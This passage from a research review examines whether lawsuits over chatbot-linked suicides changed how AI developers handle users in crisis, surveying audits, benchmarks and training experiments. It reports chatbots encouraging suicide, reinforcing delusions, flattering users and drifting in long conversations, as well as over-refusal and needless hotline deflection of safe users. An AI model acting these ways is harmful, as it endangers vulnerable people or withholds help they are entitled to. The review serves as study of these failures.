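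This comparison probably understates the effect of the suits because it treats Anthropic and Meta as unaffected. Their executives read about Adam Raine too, and their lawyers could see that their companies might face a similar suit. If *Raine* led Anthropic to work harder on long conversations, the suit improved Claude as well as ChatGPT, and comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would hide that improvement. This kind of spillover is plausible, since Galasso and Luo found that competitors of sued device makers also changed their behavior.

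Only changes from before October 2024 fully avoid this problem, and few are documented. Two examples are Anthropic's first sycophancy tests and OpenAI's break with Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology. Around 2020 Gretchen Krueger, an OpenAI policy researcher, tested how the technology handled questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. After an internal debate, the two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred outside developers from using its models for adult content. OpenAI thus withdrew from these uses years before any family sued it.

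### What people in a position to know say

Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, has denied that the lawsuits led to the ban on open-ended chat for minors. He told TIME that the timing had nothing to do with the suits and cited new research on the risks of long-term chatbot use, including sycophancy. He told Metz, a Bloomberg reporter, that the company would eventually have imposed the ban anyway. But when the company announced the ban, it cited regulatory scrutiny as at least part of the reason (Fortune, 2025).

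Anand had reasons to leave the lawsuits out of his explanation. The company was still defending several of them, and admitting that they had forced a change could have helped the plaintiffs. He also had a business motive. According to The Media Brain's *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, the company was becoming an entertainment business and courting film studios. Anand welcomed the Senate bill to ban companion apps for minors, which would have stopped teenagers from moving to his competitors. His claim that the company's own ban would have come eventually is plausible, but the suits may still have brought it forward.

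OpenAI's position is similar, since its lawyers had good reason to want its promise to improve its technology "independent of any litigation". On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that recent cases had made it publish its plans early. That admission is more informative because it does not help the company's defense, but it concerns when OpenAI announced its plans, not necessarily when it carried them out.

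Former employees mostly describe what OpenAI knew before the deaths. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher, warned when he left OpenAI that AI companies were racing ahead without adequate safety measures, Fortune (2025) reported. He later studied the chats of a man who had spiraled into paranoia. Both publicly criticize OpenAI and left before it responded to the Raines. Some of the current employees who spoke to the Times had OpenAI's approval, so they had a reason to emphasize work that predated the suit. But the Times also reported much that embarrassed the company, including the Code Orange, so it is the most useful source on motives.

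Public court filings also don't seem to quote any message explaining why OpenAI added a particular safeguard after releasing a product. The November 2025 suits allege internal warnings before GPT-4o's release, and the state suits of October 2026 cite whistleblowers who say safety testing was inadequate, according to Bernard and Hendrix, but these allegations concern why OpenAI released its products.

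The suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, show how hard it is to separate the causes. The families allege that OpenAI's safety team reviewed the shooter's account in June 2025 and urged leaders to notify the police, but that the leaders overruled them. Altman apologized publicly about a week before the families sued in April 2026, so the shooting and the news coverage of it were already putting pressure on OpenAI. The company began alerting parents to bans for violent activity that July.

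Plaintiffs' lawyers blame the deaths on commercial haste. Jay Edelson, who represents the Raines and whose firm is paid only if its clients win, told Fortune (2025) that the case was about a rush "to try to win the AI race". In June 2026 the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI* (2026) still blamed growth for the missing safeguards and asked for a court order requiring them. The lawyers benefit in public from showing that lawsuits make products safer, but in court they have to argue that OpenAI has not done enough, so neither claim is good evidence of what the earlier suits achieved.

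### Which changes the suits can take credit for

The evidence that the lawsuits caused changes is strongest for Character.AI's first measures. The company announced the hotline pop-up and the separate model for minors in late 2024, many months before the FTC inquiry and the attorneys general's letters. Press coverage of Setzer's death also put pressure on the company, but much of that coverage was about the suit.

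The lawsuits probably also prompted OpenAI's alerts to parents and its human review of suicidal teenagers' chats. The company had not been looking for such users in the spring of 2025, and the alerts address the failure that the Raines allege. Meta's parental controls, announced a few weeks later under pressure from the press, would have told parents which topics their children discussed but included no comparable crisis alert.

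Other changes probably came sooner because of the suits. OpenAI's retraining with clinicians built on work that was under way by June 2025, but the company had publicly promised quick progress and released it less than six weeks after the Raines sued. Altman announced the stricter rules for teenagers on the day Matthew Raine testified in the Senate. Regulators in several places were already pushing for age checks, so OpenAI would probably have introduced some form of age prediction eventually. The same is true of Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors, by Anand's account, and probably of Google's hotline interface.

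OpenAI would probably have tried to make its models less flattering without *Raine*. The April sycophancy problem had already given the company a reason to test for it, and GPT-5 was out before the family sued. OpenAI had also tried to retire GPT-4o before the suit, so litigation had less to do with the later retirement than the timing suggests. But all of this work came after Garcia had sued a competitor, and OpenAI's internal records could show whether her case influenced it.

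## Tests of how models respond to users in crisis

Since mid-2025, OpenAI, university clinicians, advocacy groups and competing companies have run many tests of how models reply to people in despair. The tests provide evidence of how the models behave, beyond what the companies announced they meant to change. A model can fail by giving someone in danger a harmful or inadequate reply, or by deflecting someone it could safely have helped. Most of the tests look only for harmful replies, so a developer could raise its score by making its model stop engaging sooner.

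### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

When OpenAI described how it had retrained its default model with clinicians' help, it estimated that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It warned that the estimate might change materially. If that share held for the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported the following February, it would amount to about 1.35 million people. Such conversations are so rare that even an accurate detector flags many people who are in no danger.

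OpenAI estimated that undesired replies about suicide and self-harm in live traffic had fallen by 65 percent since mid-August. It counted a reply as undesired if it did "not fully comply" with the company's guides. This broad category would include a reply that encouraged suicide and, presumably, a kind and accurate one that left out something the guides required. OpenAI did not break the failures down by type or report how many safe users the new model refused. The 65 percent drop also reflects safeguards that OpenAI added around the model in the same weeks.

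OpenAI's offline tests come closer to isolating the model's own behavior. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader passed 91 percent of the retrained model's replies, compared with 77 percent of the earlier GPT-5's. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed 630 replies on the subject and found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. Across all the mental health topics they reviewed, the experts agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the score rose from 0.874 to 0.933 for messages from users who express an intent to harm themselves, and from 0.805 to 0.890 for requests for self-harm instructions.

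OpenAI trained and graded the model with the same guides, so the figures are good evidence that it learned what OpenAI intended, but not that OpenAI's idea of a good reply was right.

### Outside audits of the 2025 models

One outside audit appeared on the day the Raines sued. Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND and his colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times with each chatbot, according to HealthDay (2025). Clinicians had sorted the questions into five levels of risk. For each of the 9,000 replies, the researchers recorded whether the chatbot had answered directly.

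The chatbots generally did well with the most dangerous questions and the most harmless ones. With questions in between, they were sometimes too willing to answer and sometimes too cautious. ChatGPT directly answered questions in the second-highest risk group 78 percent of the time, 404 Media reported, while the chatbots hesitated over questions from people looking for therapeutic help. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2025), called their replies to the less extreme questions inconsistent. Gemini was the most reluctant of the three and often declined to give even basic statistics. The researchers ran these tests before the Raine suit, so the results are a useful baseline for later models.

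A direct answer is not necessarily harmful. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), by researchers at Slingshot AI, which sells the mental health chatbot Ash, reran the 30 questions with GPT-4o as the grader. One sample reply that the grader had to count as direct gives general facts and then declines to be specific.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, was much more critical of GPT-5. It sent the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse to GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and judged 53 percent of GPT-5's replies harmful, compared with 43 percent of GPT-4o's. According to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025), the Center blamed "safe-completion", a training method that teaches a model to give whatever help it safely can instead of refusing outright. OpenAI reports in *From hard refusals to safe-completions*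 that the method improved both safety and helpfulness.

The Center published its report on October 14, 2025, but its tests probably predate the retraining of October 3. The tests also mostly used requests for information, whereas OpenAI's clinicians judged replies to people in trouble, and a model could improve at one while getting worse at the other. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) reports that Slingshot later ran the Center's prompts on GPT-5.2 and found harmful replies 42 percent of the time, although the model handled direct questions about suicide well. Slingshot competes with OpenAI for some of these users and did its own grading, so its figure is only loosely comparable with the Center's.

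The Center also objected that GPT-5 kept risky conversations going. In *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, Quinn reports the accusation that OpenAI was "trading safety for engagement". But many clinicians consider an invitation to keep talking part of a good reply. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) scored replies on five elements: inviting the person to keep talking, naming the danger, showing concern, encouraging the person to reach out and giving a specific resource.

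In July 2025, Judd and colleagues asked 43 therapists and trainees to play clients who revealed one risk factor for suicide after another over seven messages. The participants wrote the messages and rated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model made by the Allen Institute for AI. The model became less likely to invite further conversation as the clients revealed more risk factors. Critics of the suits fear this kind of withdrawal. It appeared here a month before the Raines sued, in a model whose developer no family had sued. Although Garcia's suit was already public, the result suggests that ordinary training can produce withdrawal without much legal pressure.

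### Newer models in longer conversations

The largest audit of 2026 came from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and scored 14 kinds of behavior. Leading models were far less likely than their predecessors to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. Most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. A company could respond by refusing every story about suicide, but that would not give models the skill Transluce found missing, which is using the rest of the conversation to tell a novelist from a person in danger.

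Models also did worse when users only hinted at trouble than when the danger was explicit. In a test by the company Mpathic, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness, while GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. The models missed more in conversations about eating disorders, where users often present the problem as dieting or discipline.

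Simulated users with psychosis or mania drew the most concerning replies in an audit called SIM-VAIL, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. Researchers in Britain and Australia, some of them at Microsoft, published the audit in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. They ran 810 simulated conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots and scored the replies on 13 kinds of risk.

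*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in 125 configurations, which varied the instructions and the amount of reasoning. Each configuration held 200 conversations of up to 20 turns with a simulated patient. Most of the patients were at risk of suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, and some faced no risk. GPT-4o graded the conversations and matched clinicians' consensus on 94.2 percent of items in a sample of 151 transcripts.

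The models averaged 99.8 out of 100 on clinical judgment but only 79.9 on exploring risk, which includes asking how immediate the danger is and what protects the person. The worst configuration scored 22.1 on exploring risk. Claude Fable 5 had the best combined score for handling risk, at 96.1. Telling a model to act like a therapist made little difference on average, though it helped some weak models a great deal.

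*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of 25 models. Clinicians wrote the users' side of 718 conversations and a list of weighted requirements for each. Three language models graded the replies, after the researchers had checked their grading against clinicians'. The best model met 88.4 percent of the requirements and the median model met 71.4 percent. The median model avoided harmful content 94.5 percent of the time but met only 46 percent of the requirements for calming the situation. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it still missed a recommended step toward outside help, usually because its guidance was generic or incomplete.

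DistressBench's rankings have two weaknesses. Longer replies tend to score higher, and the winner, Muse Spark 1.2, wrote the longest. Its maker, Meta, also owns a large stake in Scale AI, which built the benchmark. A panel of different graders produced almost the same ranking, which makes bias in the grading less likely. Regardless of which model won, DistressBench shows, like K-Bench, that current models seldom cause obvious harm but often leave out the active part of helping.

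A chatbot's warm tone can hide what its reply leaves out. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) gave four chatbots the same opening message from a simulated teenage girl with suicidal thoughts. Grok supplied crisis lines but validated her suicidal thoughts in the same reply, so a grader that checked only for a hotline number would have passed it. Gemini later described her wish to escape as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions.

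### What happens when the user declines the hotline

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. In each conversation, a simulated user first disclosed suicidal thoughts, then declined outside help whenever the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. One language model decided during the conversation whether each reply contained a referral. Another coded the replies afterward and agreed with a human rater on 90.9 percent of judgments in a sample of 100 replies.

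The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7 percent of conversations, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after the user declined. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals by the user, while Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01. The table shows how often some of the models did four things in their replies after the user had declined.

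| Model | Urged outside help | Asked about the user's safety | Offered to keep talking | Asked what stood in the way of getting help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 97.4% | 96.8% | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 97.0% | 97.7% | 1.0% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

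Gemini 3.7 Flash comes close to the defensive chatbot that critics of the suits predict. It repeats the referral and almost never asks whether the person is safe or offers to keep talking. A test that counted only referrals would rank it first. Claude Opus 5.5 fails differently. It stops making referrals after the user first refuses one, and it often presents itself as the person's support. It had not forgotten about outside help, since it brought the subject up again in 76 percent of conversations after the user changed the subject to history. The percentages for Claude are based on little more than one reply per conversation, because the researchers stopped sending refusals once a model stopped making referrals.

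None of the 17 chatbots combined persistence, attention to safety, candor about its limits and curiosity about why the person did not want help. Crisis training teaches laypeople to find out what is stopping someone from seeking help, but the chatbots rarely tried to do this. Nepal and colleagues do not claim to know how persistent a chatbot should be.

### Tests of over-refusal

The two best-known tests of over-refusal are several years old. XSTest collected harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and OR-Bench did the same with tens of thousands of automatically generated prompts. Both detect models that refuse because of alarming words, but they are of little use for testing responses to a grieving user, who may receive a polite answer that avoids the subject.

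Outright refusal on mental health topics is now rare. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental health conversations, and only two models refused any. Claude Opus 5 refused 10 and Claude Fable 5 refused three. Most of Opus 5's refusals were responses to ordinary requests, either questions about psychiatric medication or clinicians' requests about their patients. Three language models graded the answers, but refusals could be counted without grading because the model returned nothing.

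Needless referrals are more common and harder to count. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) examined simulated therapy exercises, including one in which trauma patients revisit a painful memory. Graders flagged 274 cases in which models inappropriately brought up crisis lines or emergency services. Gemini accounted for 139 and Claude Sonnet for two. These are raw counts from exercises that few chatbot users attempt, but the gap between models suggests that developers can train a model to tell therapy from an emergency.

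*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared how models word their refusals and found that refusals about suicide and self-harm were the most caring in style. About 40 percent of them still expressed a negative attitude toward the request, although clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental response.

Reducing refusals does not by itself make replies safer. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight mostly small models more than 3,000 real social media posts about suicide or self-harm and had GPT-5-nano grade the replies. With no special instructions, Phi-4-mini refused or deflected 20.9 to 28.4 percent of posts, depending on the source, and Llama-3.1-8B 9.5 to 18.9 percent. Most of the other models almost never refused.

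The researchers then told the models which signs of suicidal thinking each post contained. On posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people, Llama's refusals fell from 12.9 to 1.2 percent, but the share of its replies with at least one risky feature rose from 55.5 to 71.8 percent. Written guidance from clinicians worked much better, reducing risky replies in 22 of 24 comparisons and reducing refusals among the models that refused most. The small models matter because a developer with little money might well build a companion app on one.

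Filters produce their own refusals. Rein and colleagues found that one model, as its provider served it, returned nothing in 7.5 percent of conversations. This happened in 34.2 percent of conversations that followed an escalating pattern but only 0.8 percent of those about planning a suicide. Many older safety tests would have counted each empty response as a success. Crisis alerts can also be unreliable. The suicide-crisis alert in ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, appeared inconsistently when users described specific plans, according to an Icahn School of Medicine study covered in Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (2026).

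*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues that designing chatbots to avoid liability by refusing people in crisis is a "missed opportunity". Seven of its authors worked at Microsoft, which is now a defendant in the coordinated proceeding. Their argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company that would prefer less liability.

### Why one score misleads

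In an invented example of how the two errors interact, two models each handle 10,000 conversations that mention suicide. The cautious model gives a harmful reply to 2 percent of users in real danger and needlessly deflects 40 percent of users who are safe. The engaged model's rates are 6 percent and 5 percent.

| Share of users in danger | Cautious model: harmful replies | Cautious model: needless deflections | Engaged model: harmful replies | Engaged model: needless deflections |
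|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 3,960 | 6 | 495 |
| 10% | 20 | 3,600 | 60 | 450 |
| 50% | 100 | 2,000 | 300 | 250 |

The cautious model scores 98 percent on a test in which every user is in danger and 60 percent on a test in which every user is safe. The engaged model scores 94 and 95 percent. A model that answered every message with a hotline number could score close to 100 percent on the first test but would score zero on the second.

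Which model is better depends on the share of users who are in danger. If 1 percent are, the cautious model avoids four harmful replies but produces 3,465 extra deflections, or about 870 for each harmful reply avoided. If half are, it produces about nine for each. Someone who considers a harmful reply as bad as 100 needless deflections should prefer the engaged model when fewer than about 8 percent of users are in danger, and the cautious model above that.

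So far, the example counts a bare referral to someone in danger as a success. Suppose instead that one in ten people in danger who get a hotline number from the cautious model would ignore it but would have accepted help after a better reply. The cautious model's failure rate with people in danger then rises from 2 percent to 11.8 percent, and the engaged model is better whatever share of users are in danger. Tests of models cannot show whether people do ignore the number.

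### The results beside the dates of the suits

Test results since 2025 point more to better behavior than to growing refusal. In mid-2025, before the Raine suit, ChatGPT answered many risky questions directly, while Gemini held back even on safe ones. By August 2026, Transluce found that newer models explicitly encouraged suicide much less often, and 18 of the 20 models in HealthBench-Psych never refused. ChatGPT may well have been too restrictive in the autumn of 2025, as Altman said, but a year later models tested without an app's filters rarely refused outright.

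OpenAI's newest models fit the prediction of over-refusal least well. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna kept repeating the hotline number through about half as many user refusals as the GPT-5.6 versions they followed, while still asking about the user's safety in nearly every reply. OpenAI faces more of these suits than any other developer, so its models might have been expected to repeat the number more often. However, GPT-6 Sol acknowledged its limitations in only 13.7 percent of replies, down from 26.4 percent, and asked about safety less often once the user had changed the subject.

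Google fits the prediction better. Its older Gemini 3.1 Pro urged outside help in 43.9 percent of replies after the user had declined it, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so almost every time and stopped offering to talk. The Gavalas suit might explain the difference, but Flash is a separate line of smaller models, and Gemini was already the most reluctant chatbot in the RAND-led study, months before the suit.

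Nearly all the models made a referral in their first reply. SB 243 requires such referrals from companion chatbots, and OpenAI and Google cite them in their defense. The models diverge in the rest of the conversation, which is harder for a court to check. The economic theory predicts roughly this pattern, though OpenAI trained its models to make referrals before any family sued. The Chinese developers in the audit, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not defendants in these suits, and their models made the referral too. Nepal and colleagues gave the models no standing instructions, so the referrals appear to come from training rather than from a rule in an app.

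Better evidence on timing would require testing models from before and after each suit on the same long conversations, including some with users who are not at risk. Researchers had a chance to do this with GPT-4o, which outside developers could still use after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT.

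## Experiments on whether safety training changes dispositions

Audits can show that a new model behaves differently from an old one, but they seldom show why, because developers change many things between versions. Experiments that vary one part of a model's training, or add one safeguard around the model, come closer to explaining the difference. They also help show which of the fixes a court might reward would change how a chatbot treats someone in despair, and which would leave the model itself unchanged.

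### How refusal training works

Developers usually teach refusal in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect harmful requests, pair each with a written refusal and adjust the model until it tends to produce similar refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and they adjust the model toward the kinds of answers that scored well.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) shows that a developer could make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its answers. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Given 330 harmful requests, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize." A version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers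 to 68.6 percent of the requests, but to only 2.1 percent when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot." Even without safety training, the model had learned from ordinary text that such an apology is seldom followed by the thing refused.

The researchers then compared the models with and without safety training, token by token, and found that most of the difference was at the start of the answer. They plausibly attributed this to how the models are trained. People who write example refusals don't write answers that start harmfully and then change course, and in reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that a grader would penalize. Qi and colleagues extended the effect further into the answer by training on examples that begin harmfully and then recover.

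Depth in this sense is how far into one answer the training reaches. This differs from deeper alignment, because a model could refuse firmly throughout an answer and still be useless to a grieving teenager. The families allege that ChatGPT gave hotline numbers and harmful replies in the same conversations, which looks similar to what Qi and colleagues found. But Qi and colleagues studied single answers to harmful requests, and harmful replies that emerge over weeks of conversation may have other causes.

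These findings are about models from 2023 and 2024, but *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that the weakness has persisted since then. The paper compared a standard method of safety training with one that presents the training material in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly over the whole answer, and 2.7 times as strongly in the middle, where the effect of standard training has typically faded. Developers can make safety training reach further into an answer, but the standard method does not do this.

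### Refusal inside the model

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that one pattern, or direction, controlled refusal in each chat model it tested. The pattern was in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Strengthening the pattern made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model refuse far fewer harmful ones. These results suggest that refusal depended more on whether this pattern was present than on a judgment about what the user needed.

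*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, a later paper by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), compared 11 sets of prompts, including dangerous requests, requests for professional advice and questions too vague to answer. Different kinds of refusal had different directions, but strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model worded its refusal. Joad and colleagues adjusted three fairly small models while they ran and did not retrain them, so the result is only suggestive for training. It fits the worry that a developer that simply pushes for more refusals will also get over-refusal.

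A model may also detect harm without acting on it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarizes work showing that a model's internal recognition of harm and its refusal are separate mechanisms. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the recognition grows stronger as a harmful answer gets longer. If models can also detect a user's despair without acting on it, which these studies did not test, a developer's main task may be to train the model to act on danger it already detects.

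### Safe-completions

OpenAI published its safe-completion method on August 11, 2025, two weeks before the Raines sued. Refusal training teaches a model to either answer or refuse each request, which works badly when the user's purpose is unclear. OpenAI instead trained its model to give the most useful answer that stays within its safety rules.

In the fine-tuning stage, a model reads the written rules for the topic and chooses whether to answer fully, give general guidance without the dangerous detail, or decline with a short reason and an offer of alternatives. OpenAI then trains on these answers with the rules removed from the request, so the model learns to apply the rules from memory.

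In reinforcement learning, one grader scores the answer's safety, *s*, and another scores its helpfulness, *h*, each from 0 to 1. The reward is the product, *h* × *s*, so a dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that withholds the dangerous part and helps with the rest might score 1 and 0.7, for a reward of 0.7. The helpfulness grader also gives credit for supporting the user's "underlying well-being and goals", so in principle a reply that contains only a crisis redirect should get a low reward.

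OpenAI tested safe-completion training on two pairs of models. The models in the first pair differed only in their safety training. The second pair was two released models, o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. Human reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 requests related to illegal behavior, many of them harmless.

| Pair | Training | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
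|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Matched models | Safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | Refusal (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | Safe-completion (GPT-5 Thinking) | 90% | 56% |

The matched pair is better evidence, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways. Automated graders also scored answers to about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT traffic. In the matched pair, the new method was safer on requests with an unclear purpose and about equally safe on the rest, apart from a small decline on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing. The remaining failures were also milder. Among unsafe answers to questions about biological weapons and similar risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

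This is good evidence that a developer can reduce refusals without making its model less safe. But the listed test topics were wrongdoing, sexual content, hate speech and private information, not suicide. The graders also scored one answer at a time, so the method did not directly reward a model for how a user fared over a month. On the day the Raine suit was filed, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 gave over 25 percent fewer "non-ideal" replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, but it did not separate the effect of safe-completions from GPT-5's other changes.

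### What happens as a conversation grows

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that a model can give a safe first reply and unsafe ones later, a problem OpenAI had already admitted in its own safeguards. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes harm that builds up without any single obvious violation, as users who are comforted over a long period come to depend on the chatbot. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) ran simulations based on real cases and found that 54.8 percent of harmful replies came in the first two stages of a crisis, when users expressed their distress indirectly.

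The most realistic experiment, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), used the chat logs of 18 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. It took 589 stretches of these conversations and had newer models reply at each point. The new replies were never added to the conversation, so every model replied to the same history. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 percent of the time with the normal history and 41.1 percent of the time with 350 earlier messages added. Another language model graded the replies and matched human judgments 77.9 percent of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain.

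Newer training still made a large difference. GPT-4o, run again on these conversations, reinforced delusions in 50.3 percent of its replies, compared with 15.6 percent for GPT-5.4, which almost never helped users toward harm. But progress was uneven. The older GPT-4 Turbo reinforced delusions less often than GPT-4o, in 32.3 percent of its replies, and even GPT-5.4 did worse with longer conversation histories.

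In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) found that a long conversation made some models riskier and others safer. They gave five models the same invented conversation with a user who comes to believe that reality is a simulation, and tested each model with none of the conversation, the first 50 turns and all 116. Human raters who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 to 1.50 to 2.12 as the history grew, and Gemini 3 Pro's also rose. Grok 4.1 Fast was risky from the start. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer with more history. These two models often used their established relationship with the user to help, for example by taking responsibility for earlier mistakes so that a change of course would not feel like a betrayal.

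The researchers added no instructions and tested the models outside their consumer apps, so the result mostly reflects the models' own dispositions. It is the strongest evidence that training can produce a model whose good behavior lasts through a long conversation. However, the researchers usually collected only one reply for each combination of prompt and history, and a 116-turn conversation is much shorter than months of daily use. The experiment also does not show that liability produces such models, because no family had sued Anthropic, and families had begun suing OpenAI less than four months before it released GPT-5.2.

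Another experiment shows that a model can recognize a crisis and still respond poorly. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user sliding toward psychosis. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never treated the messages as a possible mental health problem. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated them as one from day 21 but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized a possible problem on day 3 and advised the user to disengage on 28 of the 30 days, which the researchers considered premature.

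Haiku's behavior resembles the withdrawal that critics of the suits fear. On 23 days, Claude Opus 4.5 was supportive while also advising disengagement, so a model can do both. The raters often disagreed about how supportive a reply was, so the comparison of supportiveness is less certain than the day counts.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, offer an explanation for some of these failures. Training gives a model a default character, the helpful assistant, but "only loosely tethers" the model to it. They measured how far three open models' activations moved from that character in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to it when helping with code or writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The user's latest message predicted a model's position far better than it predicted the change since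 the previous reply. Conversation length alone may therefore matter less than what people in distress tend to write about.

OpenAI tried to fix this problem directly with its May 2026 training. It reported that safe responses improved by 50 percent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16 percent in conversations about harming others. It gave no starting scores, so the 50 percent gain could be a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90. OpenAI designed and graded the tests itself, but the gain suggests that retraining can improve how a model uses earlier warning signs.

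### Whether less flattery helps people in distress

The families blame sycophancy for much of the harm, so it matters whether training a model to flatter less also improves its replies to people in distress. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested the reverse in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, then trained five models on them, including GPT-4o. The warmer models had higher error rates on factual and medical questions, by 7.4 percentage points on average and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs.

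The warmer models refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a test of refusals would have missed the change. Two models trained to sound colder did about as well as the originals, or better. Training meant to change only tone had therefore changed how truthful the models were, most of all with sad users. This supports the complaint that displays of empathy can be dangerous. But the tests used questions with checkable answers, and a cold model that gets its facts right may still respond badly to someone in despair.

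Experiments that train models not to flatter have mostly used conversations very unlike those of such users. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), for example, used quiz questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) studied more similar conversations. It found sycophancy in 25 percent of conversations about relationships, compared with 9 percent of all personal guidance conversations. Claude flattered people more when they pushed back, so Anthropic created artificial relationship conversations based on the ways people did this and trained new models on them.

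Claude Opus 4.7 was then sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and the rate also fell across guidance on other subjects. A change in disposition should produce this kind of improvement beyond the subject of the training. Anthropic cautioned that it could not say how much the new training data contributed, because other things had also changed between the models.

The improvement may not extend to every kind of closeness. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, Opus 4.7 showed relational behaviors, such as expressing romantic affection for the user, in 27.0 percent of replies, about twice the rate of the smaller and older Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had earlier found similar unevenness in a single model, Opus 4.5. When the model took over older conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, it responded appropriately 91 percent of the time,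 compared with 36 percent for Opus 4.1. But it seldom corrected course in a similar test with possibly sycophantic conversations. Anthropic had not selected those conversations for bad replies, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, a model that handles an open crisis well can evidently go along with a user's mistaken ideas.

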